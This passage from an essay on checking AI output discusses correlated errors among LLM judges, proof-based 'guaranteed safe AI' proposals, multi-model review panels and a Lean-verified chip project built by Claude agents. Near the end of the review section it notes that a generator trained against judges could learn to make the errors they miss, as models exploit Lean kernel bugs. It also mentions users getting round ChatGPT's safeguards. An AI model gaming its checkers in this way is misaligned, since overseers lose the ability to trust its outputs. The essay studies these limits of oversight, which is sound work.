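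Later models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from the test set RewardBench, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If each judge errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, then once one judge has erred, the chance that another errs too is

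p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.6.

The figure would be 0.08 if the judges' errors were independent. All of Littlewood's comparable figures for redundant hardware were below 0.6, so these judges are more likely to fail together than the hardware is.

Choosing models from different companies did not help much. Across six frontier models, the most capable kind, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three models from Google. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even decision models, a different kind of judge that is cheaper and faster to run, made errors that correlated with those of language models. Shared training may explain this, but so may disagreement among the people who supplied the reference grades, in which case some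 of the shared "errors" are defensible answers.

### Requiring proofs from AI systems

Some researchers would avoid relying on such judges by requiring a proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) extended Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code to advanced AI. In this plan, AI models would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code with a proof that it meets a formal specification. Secure hardware would run only code whose proof it had checked. Drones and DNA-synthesis machines would likewise act only after checking a proof.

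Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, to be too messy to verify and to serve mostly to generate outputs that could be checked. The appeal, as with a Lean proof, is that the check does not depend on the generator's honesty or intentions. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. That is true of a consistent logic but not of every program that implements one, as the false Collatz disproof showed three years later.

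In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure. They argued that testing cannot give this much assurance. For example, OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

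The world model is part of the trusted base, like the description of the Sparc processor in Appel's checker. But the world model may have to cover human behaviour, and there is no manual to check that against. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. A guarantee over many steps therefore needs either an extremely accurate world model or one that allows for many possible behaviours at once, though the second option makes the proof harder.

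Dalrymple worked at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose Safeguarded AI programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned the selection for one strand of the programme and was widening another, which had aimed at the control of physical systems, into a set of tools for mathematical assurance in software, hardware and other areas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* starts from the problem that AI agents write software faster than people can verify it. Software is a sensible place to start because a program, unlike most of the world, already has a meaning precise enough for a proof.

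### Who specifies harm

The main objection to these proposals, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss themselves, is that most harms have no agreed formal specification. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on that person's circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead ban something easier to define, such as recommending more than the maximum dose of a medicine. The chatbot could still follow this rule while recommending the maximum dose of two medicines that contain the same ingredient. A rule that usually prevents harm may stop doing so once a capable system looks for the best way to satisfy it.

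Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a whole system can have a clear safety specification even when some of its parts do not. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything and check the whole car against that. They also suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time.

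These guarantees would be valuable, but each covers only what is in its specification. A synthesiser that won't make any pathogen on a list may still make a new one. Tegmark and Omohundro report that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A system with that code could satisfy a requirement for valid credentials even if the user had guessed the code, because a guessed code is still valid.

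Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they too need some formal statement of what a system should do. They expect AI models to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications differ. This could make omissions easier to find, but people would still have to decide which specification they wanted.

### What a second reviewer adds

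Imperfect reviewers can be used where nobody can write a specification, because a reviewer can object to a bad answer without a definition of harm. A reviewer that misses half of all errors is still useful if it catches some that the others miss, so it helps to choose reviewers that differ.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed the texts, and its score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its reports that were correct. It scored 27.1% when it reviewed a text in the conversation where it had written it and 28.6% in a fresh conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

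Adding a different model as a reviewer made more difference. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. Claude's results are also harder to verify because Song has only records transcribed after the reviews, not the raw output.

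Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost no gain from a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their majority vote with the most common answer among 100 people. On 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

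To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli divided the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 questions and were wrong on 29 of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree unanimously on a wrong answer.

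Eckhardt and Lee's model attributes joint failures to inputs that are hard for everyone. But questions that divided people explained only 6.8% of the gap between Kohli's panel and an independent one. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that controlling for difficulty to smaller models barely changed the correlation between frontier models on RewardBench. Frontier models may therefore fail together on questions that look easy to people and weaker models, which would make those questions hard to pick out for extra review.

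Kohli's comparison is somewhat unfair to panels, because users do not know in advance which judge will turn out best. The rule for combining reviews also matters. A majority vote misses a mistake that only one of nine judges notices. Song counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, which resembles believing a proof only if every checker accepts it. That rule benefits from any difference between reviewers. It causes few false alarms with proof checkers, which rarely reject a valid proof, but model reviewers raise many, and somebody has to examine them. Song's earlier work found that a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more of the errors.

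Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can slightly improve its majority vote. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety questions. But GPT, Claude and Grok on their own reached 93.3% on RewardBench, so adding weaker judges is not always worthwhile.

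For panels that judge factual claims without consulting sources, *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim, and sends the claims in those cases to be checked against evidence. A source that supports a claim is a limited certificate, because a simple program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the quotation supports the claim.

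None of these experiments tested a generator trained to pass the judges' checks. Such a generator could learn to make the errors the judges miss, just as models trained against Lean can learn to exploit a kernel's bugs. If the judges miss many of the same errors, the generator has more ways to get a wrong answer past all of them.

### From an application to a chip

Large projects can combine proofs with other checks. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes five weeks in July and August 2026 when Hickey directed a small group of Claude agents. They wrote a compiler, software to run several tasks at once, and a processor design, which Hickey submitted for manufacture. He reviewed none of the proofs and relied on Lean's own kernel to check them, so he cites the de Bruijn criterion in its small-kernel sense.

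Lean's kernel checks the link from the specification to the design files generated from it. Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog, and chip-design software turns the Verilog into a netlist, a list of components and the connections between them. No general tool for importing Verilog into Lean existed, so a program called Yosys uses a SAT solver to check that the Verilog matches the generated files and that the netlist matches the Verilog. The solver looks for an input on which two circuits give different outputs. For example, no values of a and b make "not both a and b" differ from "not a, or not b", so their circuits are equivalent. A further check of the step from Verilog to netlist, called a miter, also compares the outputs of two circuits. If the solver supplied a proof each time it found that no such input exists, a separate program could check that proof too.

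The proofs cover only part of the processor. The design submitted on 10 August had 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit. Of these, 288 (32%) came from files generated by the part of the project checked in Lean. The rest came from Verilog that the agents had written directly.

Three agents built the checkers for the hardware links, and the checkers disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them. Working separately exposed some problems, but all the agents were Claude models, so they may have shared misunderstandings that caused no disagreement. Such misunderstandings could also have kept errors out of the project's error log, whose numbering reached 256 in its first two weeks. The logged errors include citations that were out of date and measurements that the agents had applied too broadly, neither of which a proof checker would detect. The log cannot show how many such errors the agents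 missed.

Hickey also wanted people to be able to read what the agents had proved. For each specification, the agents wrote a simpler statement and proved in Lean that the specification implies it. The simpler statement can therefore omit part of what the agents proved, but it can't add anything to it. The reader still has to decide whether the simpler statement covers everything that matters.

Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the record. The project began on 6 July, and Lean's official kernel contained the bug behind the false Collatz disproof until 28 July, so Hickey's claim that the kernel makes such an error structurally impossible is too strong. An ordinary proof is unlikely to have triggered the bug by accident, and anyone can check the published proofs with a repaired kernel. Testing the hardware will take longer, because the manufacturer estimates that it will deliver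 the chip in May 2027. Hickey leaves the physics of the silicon, which the proofs do not cover, to other specialists.
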